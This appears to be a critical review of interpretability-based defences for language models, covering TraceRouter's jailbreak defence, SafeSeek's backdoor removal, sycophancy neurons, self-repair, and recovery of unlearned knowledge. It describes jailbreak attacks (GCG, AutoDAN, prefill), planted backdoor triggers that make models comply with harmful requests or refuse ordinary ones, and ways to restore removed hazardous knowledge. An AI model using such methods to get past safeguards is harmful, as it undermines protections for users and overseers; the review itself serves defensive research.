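The 12-edge cut in GPT-2 lowered the toxicity of the model's completions by about a quarter. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects in newer models. In its tests, the method raised the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B withstood from 63.2% to 99.6%. The paper attributes this to severing the paths that carry harmful content, but that explanation is doubtful because the method suppresses neurons and never isolates a path.

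### How TraceRouter works

TraceRouter applies to language models, image generators and models that take both text and images. It needs matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and it has five steps:

1. Find the *onset layer*, where the harmful meaning first stands out. At each layer, measure the average attention between the words that make a prompt harmful and the nouns they modify. Subtract the amount by which attention to the other words changes between the harmful prompt and its harmless partner. The onset layer is the first one where the result peaks.
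2. Use a sparse autoencoder to split that layer's activations into features. Multiply how often each feature is active by its average strength, and keep the features for which this product rises most on harmful prompts.
3. Use the decoder to find the neurons in the onset layer to which these features correspond most strongly. These are the *source neurons*. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activation vector.
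4. Set the source neurons to zero, rerun the later layers, and give every later neuron $m$ a *feature influence score*.
5. In each later layer, mark the neurons with the highest scores and multiply their activations by $1 - s$, where $s$ is the *suppression factor*.

The influence score and the suppression are

$$\text{FIS}(m) = f(m)\, \mu(m)\, \mathbb{E}\,|a_m - \hat{a}_m|, \qquad \tilde{Z} = (1-s)\,(M \odot Z) + (1-M) \odot Z$$

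Here $f(m)$ is how often neuron $m$ is positive, and $\mu(m)$ is its average value when positive. Its activation is $a_m$ normally and $\hat{a}_m$ when the source neurons are silenced. $Z$ is the layer's activation vector, and the mask $M$ has a 1 for each marked neuron and a 0 for each of the others.

The first step suits a short image prompt, where one adjective makes a noun harmful. A jailbreak prompt may be several paragraphs long and contain no such pair of words, and the paper does not explain how the words are chosen in that case.

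### Defence rates

The tests on language models used five kinds of attack. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that stops the model refusing, and AutoDAN generates jailbreak prompts that read more naturally. The other three were a fixed jailbreak template, a *prefill* (the attacker writes the start of the model's answer), and the template and prefill combined. The defence rate is the share of attacks that fail, averaged here over the five kinds.

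| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 6.6% |
| DeepAug | 60.2% | 31.2% |
| DeRTa | 83.2% | 62.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 97.4% | 90.6% |
| HumorReject | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| TraceRouter | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The four competing methods all train the model further, while TraceRouter leaves the weights unchanged and changes activations as the model runs. Llama's improvement comes mostly from the prefill attacks. Unmodified Llama withstood 98% of the template attacks but only 2% of those that combined a template with a prefill, and TraceRouter raised that 2% to 99%.

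The lead over HumorReject is small. The scores for individual attacks are all whole percentages, so each attack may have used 100 prompts, in which case the difference on Llama would be four answers out of 500. Accuracy on a multilingual test of general knowledge fell from 71.3% to 70.5% for Llama and from 63.0% to 62.5% for Mistral.

### Suppressing a neuron is not cutting an edge

Suppose a later neuron receives 2 from the source neurons and 3 from elsewhere, so its activation is 5. Cutting the edges from the source neurons would leave 3. TraceRouter with $s = 1$ leaves 0, because it removes the neuron's whole activation, including the 3 from elsewhere. With $s = 2$, the activation becomes −5.

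This matters because Shi and colleagues prefer $s = 2$ for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image generator they used for most of their detailed checks. They measured how many prompts likely to produce nudity did not produce it, and how well the images matched their prompts (the CLIP score).

| $s$ | Effect on the marked neurons | Defence rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 82.2% | 31.34 |
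| 1 | Set to zero | 92.8% | 31.29 |
| 2 | Reversed | 99.2% | 31.27 |
| 3 | Reversed and doubled | 99.7% | 29.32 |
| 5 | Reversed and quadrupled | 99.8% | 28.52 |

Removing the signal stopped about 60% of the nudity that the original model produced, while reversing it stopped about 96%. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from adding an opposite signal, which is closer to steering the model than to cutting a pathway. The effect of repeated reversal is also unclear. If the marked activations belong to the residual stream and two successive layers mark the same neuron, the second reversal undoes the first.

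Another experiment in the paper suppressed only the source neurons. This worked less well than the full method in all three kinds of model, and Shi and colleagues conclude that a defence has to cut the whole path. But if the harmful signal came only from the source neurons, suppressing them would leave the later neurons with nothing harmful to carry. Since suppressing the later neurons as well improves the result, either harmful content also reaches them by other routes, or changing them alters the output for some other reason.

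### What the influence score selects

The influence score uses the absolute size of a change, so it doesn't distinguish neurons that the source excites from neurons that it inhibits. Suppose silencing the source lowers one neuron's activation from 5 to 3 and raises another's from 3 to 5. If both neurons are always active, they score 5 × 2 = 10 and 3 × 2 = 6, and both may end up in the mask. A neuron that helps the model refuse harmful requests could also score highly, since it responds strongly to harmful content.

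Liu, Li and Wu (2026) had this problem with a different method in *Perturbation Probing*, where they ranked neurons by absolute change. Ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top 10, because some of the additional neurons had the opposite effect.

*TraceRouter* argues mathematically in its appendix that suppression must reduce harm. The argument assumes that a neuron's influence score is proportional to its effect on the output, but the formula for the score does not use the output. The appendix also argues that useful abilities survive because the masked and unmasked parts of the activation are orthogonal. This is true of any two groups that share no neurons, and a single feature can still extend across both groups. The method uses the sparse autoencoder only to choose the source neurons, so the autoencoder does not help with this in the later layers.

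Shi and colleagues also compared the chosen neurons with random neurons of similar strength, again on the nudity prompts. Suppressing the random neurons lowered the defence rate from 82.2% to 68.7%, whereas suppressing the chosen ones raised it to 99.2%. This is good evidence that the selection picks out neurons relevant to nudity. Amplifying the chosen neurons lowered the rate to 72.2%, which Shi and colleagues take as proof that the path drives unsafe images. This is weaker evidence, because suppressing random neurons lowered the rate further. A fairer comparison would also amplify random neurons.

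The method also depends heavily on the choice of onset layer. When the onset was set at the layer with the highest attention score overall, or at the first layer above a threshold, the defence rate was about 63.6%, well below that of the untouched model. A wrong choice of layer can therefore make the model less safe than no defence at all. The researchers see the result as a sign that the first peak in the attention score marks a bottleneck in the flow of harmful content.

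### Attacks and settings still to test

An attacker who knows about a defence can search for prompts that defeat it. For GCG, this would mean running the gradient search on the model with its neurons already suppressed. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes such an *adaptive* attack, so the scores may apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the defence. On the image generator, a quarter of the prompts from an attack called P4D still got through. This is a large improvement on the original model, which stopped only 1.3% of them, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method effectively eliminates detours.

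The settings for language models are also missing. The researchers tuned $s$ "to balance safety and utility" but give no value for Llama or Mistral, so these models may have needed reversal too. The one autoencoder size that they state, 3,072 features at four times the width of the activations, implies activations of 768 numbers. Llama-3-8B's have 4,096. (The appendix tests autoencoders 16 to 128 times as wide as the activations, which doesn't match the stated factor of four either.)

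*TraceRouter* reports no test of how often the defended models refuse harmless requests. A model that refused anything resembling a dangerous question would do well against all five attacks and might lose little on a multiple-choice knowledge test. According to the paper's lay summary for ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, the results need broader replication.

### Narrower targets

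Other researchers have targeted more specific behaviours, which makes the effects of a cut easier to check. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removed *backdoors*, hidden responses that a model learns to give when its input contains a trigger. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) stopped a classifier from relying on gender. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) controlled whether a model answers from its memory or from the text in its prompt. Liu and colleagues targeted sycophancy.

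| Attempt | What it removes | Data needed | Main effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 0.08% to 0.42% of neurons | 100 examples and the trigger | Backdoor success falls from 86–100% to 0–15% | Up to 3.3 points lost on general tests |
| Marks and colleagues | 55 features | Labelled biographies and a person to judge 67 features | Accuracy on professions rises from 61.9% to 88.5% | Not tested outside the classifier |
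| Jin and colleagues | Whole attention heads | Questions with a false statement attached | Use of memory rises from 49.7% to 93.7%, or use of the text from 50.3% to 88.8% | Not measured |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 20 neurons | Matched true and false claims | Giving in to a user falls from 36.7% to 0% | The model stops correcting false claims |

All four remove neurons, features or heads, and none cuts a single edge.

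### Backdoors

SafeSeek learns which neurons to remove by training a mask, much as Edge Pruning does for edges. It treats every output of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLP blocks, as a neuron. If $G$ is the model with the backdoor, $G_{\text{clean}}$ is the model after the cut and $T(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, training lowers

$$\ell\big(G_{\text{clean}}(x),\, G(x)\big) + \ell\big(G_{\text{clean}}(T(x)),\, G(x)\big)$$

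where $\ell$ measures the difference between two responses. The first term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. The second makes it respond to a triggered input as if the trigger were absent. A penalty limits the number of neurons removed. Training the mask took about 30 minutes.

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A nonsense phrase made the model refuse ordinary requests, the letters "cf" made it comply with harmful ones, and rewriting a news story as poetry made it misclassify the story. They then cut pathways to remove each backdoor and tested the result on a dataset they hadn't used to plant the backdoor or find the cut. The refusal backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0.4% in Llama and from 99.6% to 5.5% in Qwen. The poetry backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 6.6% in Qwen but only to 30.1% in Llama.

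The models mostly kept their general abilities. After the refusal backdoor was removed, Llama's score on school maths problems fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. The largest drops were 3.3 points, on MMLU for Llama after the poetry backdoor was removed and on maths for Qwen after the "cf" backdoor was removed.

A low attack rate does not prove that a cut removed only the backdoor, as one of the paper's controls shows. SafeSeek rounds its masks to 0 or 1 throughout training and calculates gradients as if it had not rounded them. Without this technique, the cut also reduced the refusal backdoor's success rate to 0%, but the model then scored 0% on maths and 25.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

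SafeSeek also trains a second mask to find a circuit that can produce the backdoor by itself. For the refusal backdoor, this circuit contained about 1.7% of Llama's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen's. The cleaned model keeps nearly all of these neurons (1.70% of all neurons in Llama and 6.75% in Qwen), which suggests that the circuit overlaps with the model's normal abilities, although Yu and colleagues describe it as separate. The cut still stopped the backdoor, so either the few missing neurons were essential or the rest of the model now prevents the circuit from working.

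The main practical limitation is that the defender must already know the trigger. A defender who does can also train the backdoor away, and in a related experiment Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the circuit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. The backdoors were also easy targets in one respect, because training was brief and used only 1,000 examples, a tenth of them with the trigger. Longer training might produce a less concentrated backdoor. People can also use the same tools to disable a model's safeguards.

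### Unintended cues

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses in biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Every professor in the training biographies was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore get every training example right by using gender alone, and the training data could not reveal this mistake.

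Their editing method, SHIFT, first finds the sparse-autoencoder features that affect the classifier's accuracy, using gradients to estimate the effect of setting each one to zero. It found 67. A person then looked at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession. SHIFT sets those 55 to zero. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the original data.

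The test used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" in the table is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be 50% if the classifier ignores gender. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
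| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with the correct labels for both profession and gender, and better for the group on which the classifier performed worst. When the classifier was retrained without the gender features, it learned to rely on profession. This is a stronger result than a changed answer on familiar prompts, because the training data still allowed and rewarded reliance on gender.

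Marks and colleagues also tried to select neurons by hand but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Their comparison with 55 neurons probably overstates the advantage of using features, because removing 55 neurons may have removed less of the model's computation than removing the features did. In a separate grammar task, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

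The method maps the connections between features, but SHIFT removes whole features, so it doesn't test any particular connection. Some of the deleted features promote words associated with women. A model that has to write about people needs these features, even though a classifier that only separates professors from nurses does not. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and SHIFT leaves that part unchanged because nobody can interpret it.

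### Memory or context

A model may have learned in training that Paris is the capital of France and then be given a passage that gives the capital as Rome. Jin and colleagues found that some attention heads in later layers retrieve the learned answer, while others copy the answer in the passage. They called these *memory heads* and *context heads*.

They scored each head by path patching, using a counterfactual prompt with a placeholder in place of the false capital. A head favours the text if patching its direct path to the output lowers the probability of "Rome" relative to "Paris". To make a model rely on its memory, they zeroed the outputs of the heads that most opposed the remembered answer. To make it follow the text, they zeroed the outputs of those that most opposed the text's answer. They used a development set to choose how many heads to remove.

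The percentages in the earlier table are averages over eight models, on questions about capitals. The heads found with those questions also affected other kinds of question, but not equally. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised the use of memory from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for countries' continents. In LLaMA2-7B, the same procedure raised it from 30.9% to 90.5% for continents. Pruning also raised recall of the correct answer by an average of 6.2% on ordinary questions with retrieved passages.

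An instruction sometimes works better than pruning. Telling GPT-2 XL to use the text raised its use of the false capital given there from 40.8% to 87.5%, while pruning raised it to 68.9% and the two together raised it to 95.1%. But telling the model to rely on its memory lowered its use of memory from 59.2% to 12.5%, so pruning was clearly better for that purpose.

The scoring measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, but pruning deletes the head's output for every later component. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these heads may have other functions and that the effect of pruning on the model's original abilities remains unexplored. They did not test cutting only the measured paths, which would remove less.

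### Sycophancy

Liu and colleagues found their sycophancy neurons by comparing prompts that contain a false claim with matched prompts that contain a true one. The score for neuron $n$ is

$$I_n = (d \cdot w_n)\,\big(a_n^{\text{false}} - a_n^{\text{true}}\big)$$

where $w_n$ is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream, $d$ is the direction that raises "No" relative to "Yes" in the output, and the bracket is the change in the neuron's activation. Unlike TraceRouter's score, this one takes into account whether the neuron writes towards "No" or "Yes". It requires two forward passes per prompt and no gradients, and a set of ablations then checks the candidates.

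Qwen3.5-2B was challenged with a wrong answer on 30 factual questions that it had first answered correctly. It accepted the wrong answer on 36.7% of them, and ablating 20 neurons reduced this rate to zero. Qwen3-4B, a larger model, was harder to change. Ablating 50 neurons lowered its rate from 60% to 16.7%.

The ablation also had a serious side effect. In a test with 200 common misconceptions, Qwen3.5-2B normally corrected false claims in the prompt 51.5% of the time, but it never did so after the ablation of just 10 neurons. Liu and colleagues explain both results by saying that these neurons make the model question what has just been said, which leads it to abandon its own correct answers and object to users' false claims. Pruning individual weights to reduce sycophancy, described earlier, had a similar side effect.

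Doubling the output of the same 10 neurons, instead of removing it, raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%. The researchers say this should also make the model give in more often when a user challenges a correct answer. They report doubling results only for false claims in the prompt, so that prediction is untested.

The neurons seem to control how an answer begins more than the information stored in the model. When the ablated model was asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, its answer began with agreement but then gave London as the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris as the capital of France. A correction rate of zero may therefore overstate how much accurate information the answers lost.

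The neurons' effects also depend on one another. In a test with 16 false claims, ablating either of the two most important neurons alone changed the model's response to one or two claims, while ablating both changed its response to five. Ranking the neurons by their individual effects would have underestimated the pair's combined effect.

This kind of cut does not work for every behaviour. Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Ablating the 50 highest-ranked neurons had no effect on six of them, including recalling facts, writing code and choosing between English and Chinese. The researchers conclude that those behaviours run mainly through attention, and that the neurons respond to the change in the prompt but have little influence on the output.

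## Why behaviour can survive a cut

A behaviour can survive a cut for four main reasons. Another route may already have been carrying the same information. Other components may change their output as soon as the cut takes effect. The information may remain in the model, where a different prompt or a small change to the activations can bring it out. Further training may restore what the cut removed.

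Parallel routes and compensation look alike because the model's output barely changes in either case. Researchers can tell them apart by making the cut, holding the suspected substitute's output at its value from before the cut, and letting the rest of the model run. If the behaviour survives, the substitute's original output was already enough to sustain it. If the behaviour fails, it had survived the cut alone only because the substitute changed its output.

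### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for alternative routes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Their search has three steps:

1. Copy the subject's state after some layer into all later layers at the same position. Find the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German". Beyond that layer, the subject needs no further processing.
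2. Look for a short sequence of layers that is enough to reach such a state. The output of each chosen layer goes straight into the next chosen one, and the skipped layers receive values from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. At each step, the search jumps as far ahead as it can without losing the right answer.
3. Repeat the search, but let the sequence end at any layer.

The subject was ready by layer 4.6 on average in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. When the sequence could end later, the search found a different sequence for 80.1% of Llama prompts and 82.7% of Qwen prompts. These alternatives were longer and ended at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the start of the original sequence also worked with the end of the alternative.

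The model may therefore still recall a fact after the early layers' work on it is disabled. But an alternative sequence of layers only had to differ from the original, so the two could share layers, and cutting a shared layer might stop both. The experiment also feeds the subject's embedding almost directly into a later layer, whereas after a real cut that layer would also receive whatever the earlier layers still wrote. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the models use these deeper layers this way in an ordinary run. The results are good evidence of spare capacity, but weaker evidence that the models already use parallel routes. TraceRouter's finding that suppressing only the source neurons worked less well than the full method is similarly ambiguous.

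Behaviour can survive a cut without a second route if the cut features never controlled it. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that reproduced content its training examples had warned against. Setting four related features to zero left the reproduction rate at 88%, which the paper attributes to redundant circuits. But amplifying the features had no significant effect either, so they may not have controlled the behaviour. Fine-tuning with the same features held at zero lowered the rate to 0%, which shows that training could remove the behaviour, but not that the features had carried it.

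### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of compensation is in the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their path patching in the altered model and found other heads writing the right name to the output, the eight strongest of which they called *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these eight behaved much like name movers, while one attended mainly to the wrong name and copied it. Wang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can work without them.

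In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, compensate for one another. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda published the most systematic study of self-repair up to then. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), they traced self-repair partly to normalisation, which rescales the remaining signals when one disappears, and partly to a few late MLP neurons that normally oppose an attention head and stop when it is gone. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

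Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the work shifts between heads in GPT-2 small. They set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and calculated how much each group of heads directly raised the right name's score relative to the wrong one's.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
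| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The logit difference fell by only 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects, so testing the heads one at a time would have badly underestimated their combined effect.

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell to about 1.7, which was 0.57 lower than when they removed the name movers alone. The backups' response therefore accounts for part of the repair. But about two thirds of the original logit difference remained without that response, and the direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. Those 133 include the two heads that push against the right answer, and part of the rise probably came from those two pushing less.

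### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, looks for components that matter more after a chosen set has gone. Let $S$ be that set, here the three name movers, and let $u$ be a candidate backup. The method compares the effect of removing $u$ in the altered model with the effect of removing it in the intact one:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S,u}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_u\big)$$

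Here $z_0$ holds the intact model's logits, and the subscripts show what the researchers have removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit by the same amount counts as zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

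A small example shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose a network's output is $q + (1 - q)\,b$, where $q$ is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is missing, and $b$ is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless the backup is removed, when it becomes 0. In the intact network, removing the backup doesn't change the output, and the slope of the output with respect to $b$ is zero. Both measurements would be the same for a component with no connection to the output. Once the main component is removed, removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the unconnected component still has no effect.

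In GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.941 at finding the eight documented backups among 141 heads. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best standard attribution method that Gong and colleagues ran on the intact model scored 0.665. The ranking depended on which heads were removed, since the average score fell to 0.40 when they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads matched for damage and depth. Fixing the normalisation at its original values raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling did not produce the result.

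Despite the score of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were documented backups. Gong and colleagues removed those eight heads together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart, which they call a close match, but removing random heads gave a gap of only 1.24. However, holding the method's eight heads at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups, so some of the undocumented heads seem to take part in the repair.

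The backups in this circuit are also less hidden than the small example suggests. Gong and colleagues simply measured which heads' outputs grow and shrink with the name movers' in the intact model, and this scored 0.93. Beyond this circuit, they tested 12 cases across four mechanisms, checking whether the scores predicted how much each head contributed to the repair. The rank correlation was positive in 11 cases but averaged only about 0.12.

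### A linear law for compensation

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components already oppose the main signal before any cut, and that cutting the signal only lifts this opposition rather than switching the components on.

They tested this in four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters, using pairs of true and false statements that differ in one fact. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the *core*, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the model's verdict. Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, a dose $d$ sets it to

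$$a(d) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + d\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value from the other statement. Every ablation therefore applies a dose, though often an unintended one. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement applies a dose of −1.5. This is well past the dose of 0 that would remove the signal, and it gives the later layers an exaggerated sign that the statement is false.

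Next they measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner statement, with the core dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. Their law is a straight line:

$$E_r(d) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r d$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*, because its contribution falls as the core's signal grows. A component with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

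For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line is $-0.195 - 0.653d$. The neuron lowers the preference for the right verdict by 0.85 in an ordinary run, but by only 0.20 when the core's signal is removed. In a before-and-after comparison, the difference of 0.65 would count as repair, although the neuron lowers this preference in both runs.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This shows that most of them respond to the core, but not that the response is a straight line. The evidence for that comes from a separate test, in which Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

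Those doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so many smooth curves would also have predicted the responses well. Straight lines between neighbouring measurements predicted the new points better than the law did, as did a quadratic. The response levels off past a dose of −1, so the law applies only within the range between the two statements' natural activations. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose outputs directly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold more generally.

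### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts can describe the same backup. In the small example above, the backup contributes $1 - q$. If $q$ can vary smoothly, the backup follows the linear law exactly, with an own term of 1 and a slope of −1. It contributes nothing in the intact network, so it fits Gong and colleagues' description of a dormant backup. It is also a counterweight, because the slope is present before any removal.

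The word "opposing" can also mislead, because a counterweight opposes changes in the main signal but can still favour the right answer. In the intact model, for example, the eight backups together contributed +0.57 to the right answer.

A real conflict would arise if backups had a threshold, doing nothing until the main heads had lost a certain amount of their signal. Gong and colleagues' data suggest a gradual response. They scaled the name movers down in quarters and measured the extra damage from removing a backup at each stage. The damage rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But these are averages over the backups, and several backups that switch on at different thresholds could produce much the same steady rise.

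The clearest disagreement concerns head 10.6 in GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 6, counting from zero). Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21 when the name movers are deleted. Ahmad and colleagues found no measurable response in head 10.6, although seven of the ten later heads they tested in the same circuit followed their law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far belonged to head 10.7, one of the two heads that push against the right answer. But the experiments differed in both what they changed and what they measured. Gong and colleagues deleted all three name movers and measured the head's direct contribution to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues changed only which name two of the name movers favoured and measured the head's total effect.

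An experiment to decide between the accounts would use the same heads and the same measure throughout. Researchers would vary the signal of all three name movers in small steps, from slightly above normal down to nothing, and plot each backup's contribution separately. A standing counterweight would respond to even the smallest change, contributing less when the signal rose above normal. If a backup instead switches on, its contribution would stay flat near the normal signal and rise only after a larger loss. Researchers would run the series twice, scaling the heads towards zero and then towards the opposite name, to see whether head 10.6 responds to losing the name or to losing something else that the name movers write.

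The distinction matters when extending a cut. Removing a backup that now supports the behaviour weakens the behaviour further, but neutralising the Gemma neuron would strengthen it, because that neuron still opposes the right verdict after the core's signal is gone. Conditional co-ablation doesn't separate these cases, since its score measures the size of an effect but not its direction. It also gives a low rank to a component that only opposes the behaviour less than before, so it can miss part of the compensation.

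### Suppressed information

A model can stop giving an answer while still holding the information behind it. Most of the evidence on this comes from *unlearning* rather than from cuts to traced circuits. Unlearning usually means fine-tuning a model to lose a piece of knowledge.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) built a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations as it runs, from the typical shift that unlearning causes in those activations. Adding this vector to the unlearned model recovered forgotten answers without retraining, and a vector based on Chinese questions worked about as well as one based on English. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar result for hazardous biology questions, where an unlearned model's accuracy returned to 64.7% with no change to its weights, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

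Changing the prompt is a simpler test. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that unlearning affected the model's answers differently across languages, although the internal shift was largely the same. A model that seems to have forgotten something in English may therefore still reveal it in another language. Rewording a prompt can also reveal information that a cut seemed to remove, because circuits traced from one set of prompts often miss parts that the model uses on others.

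Steering vectors and reworded prompts don't change the model's weights, so if either one recovers an answer after a cut, the model must still have held the information. Recovery after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the new training may have supplied the information.

### Relearning

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Modest retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten questions by 27 percentage points after one common unlearning method (RMU) and by 30 after a variant of it. Some other versions seemed to resist retraining only because unlearning had damaged the whole model.

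A model that tests well after unlearning may still recover the forgotten material when retrained. In *BLADE* (2026), a new method scored close to zero for leaked information on a test about invented authors, far better than most competing methods, but its score worsened after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten material. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that models with more accessible traces of the forgotten facts tended to recover more, but the correlation was only 0.35, and the traces didn't predict which facts would return. The paper cites earlier evidence that unlearning disables a shared retrieval pathway and leaves the individual facts in place. If so, retraining on a few facts could restore access to many others.

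*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that forgotten knowledge can return because existing unlearning methods mainly change the dominant directions in a model's activations, which retraining easily restores. Targeting the minor directions instead made the knowledge harder to recover.

Unrelated training also seems to bring knowledge back in some cases but not others. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased logical clauses from networks and found that they could return after training on other clauses. The new training largely reversed the weight change that had erased them, possibly because the clauses shared features. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a secret out of a test model. Fifty steps of training on background text left the secret's probability below 0.3%, whereas training on the secret itself restored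 it in one to three steps. Before either round of training, a simple classifier could still detect the secret perfectly from the edited model's activations.

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied relearning in the indirect-object circuit. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on sentences that ended with a random name in place of the right one, and the name movers lost their ability to copy the right name. After retraining on correct sentences, the same heads copied the right name again, more strongly than before. A circuit for completing date ranges also recovered. When they instead trained the original model on correct sentences, one backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Cutting only the original name movers could therefore become less effective after ordinary fine-tuning.

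The correct sentences taught the task directly, so the recovery doesn't prove that the corrupted model had kept the skill. But the same heads returned, which suggests that the model had kept much of the structure the skill depended on. Chhabra and colleagues see the recovery as a possible defence against poisoned training data, but it is a problem for anyone trying to remove a behaviour permanently.

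The best comparison for any relearning test is a model that never learned the material. If the treated model relearns much faster, the treatment suppressed something without deleting it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison by retraining a model from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The paper's method resisted relearning better than several older ones but not as well as the retrained model.

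### Cut, search again, extend and retest

Since a cut can change which components matter, a search of the intact model is not enough. A more reliable procedure would be:

1. Make the first cut and run the full model on both the original prompts and reworded ones.
2. If the behaviour survives, search again with the cut in place. Rank the remaining components by how much their effects have grown, and measure whether each now supports or opposes the behaviour.
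3. Add the components that support the behaviour to the cut, and leave out those that oppose it.
4. Repeat the search with the larger cut until further candidates do no more than randomly chosen components of the same kind.
5. Retest the result with new prompts, steering vectors and brief fine-tuning.

Repeating the search takes little compute. Gong and colleagues' first search of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads took six minutes on one graphics processor with 48 prompts. Later rounds can reuse the measurements from the intact model, which saves about half the work. But the search should also test candidates in groups, because backups can compensate for one another. With all three name movers removed, removing one backup as well lowered the logit difference by only about 0.10 on average, which makes each backup look unimportant.

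The fine-tuning test matters more when people outside the company can change the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply the cut again after each round of training and check that the cut still works. If the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, so a cut that fails this test offers little protection against a determined user.

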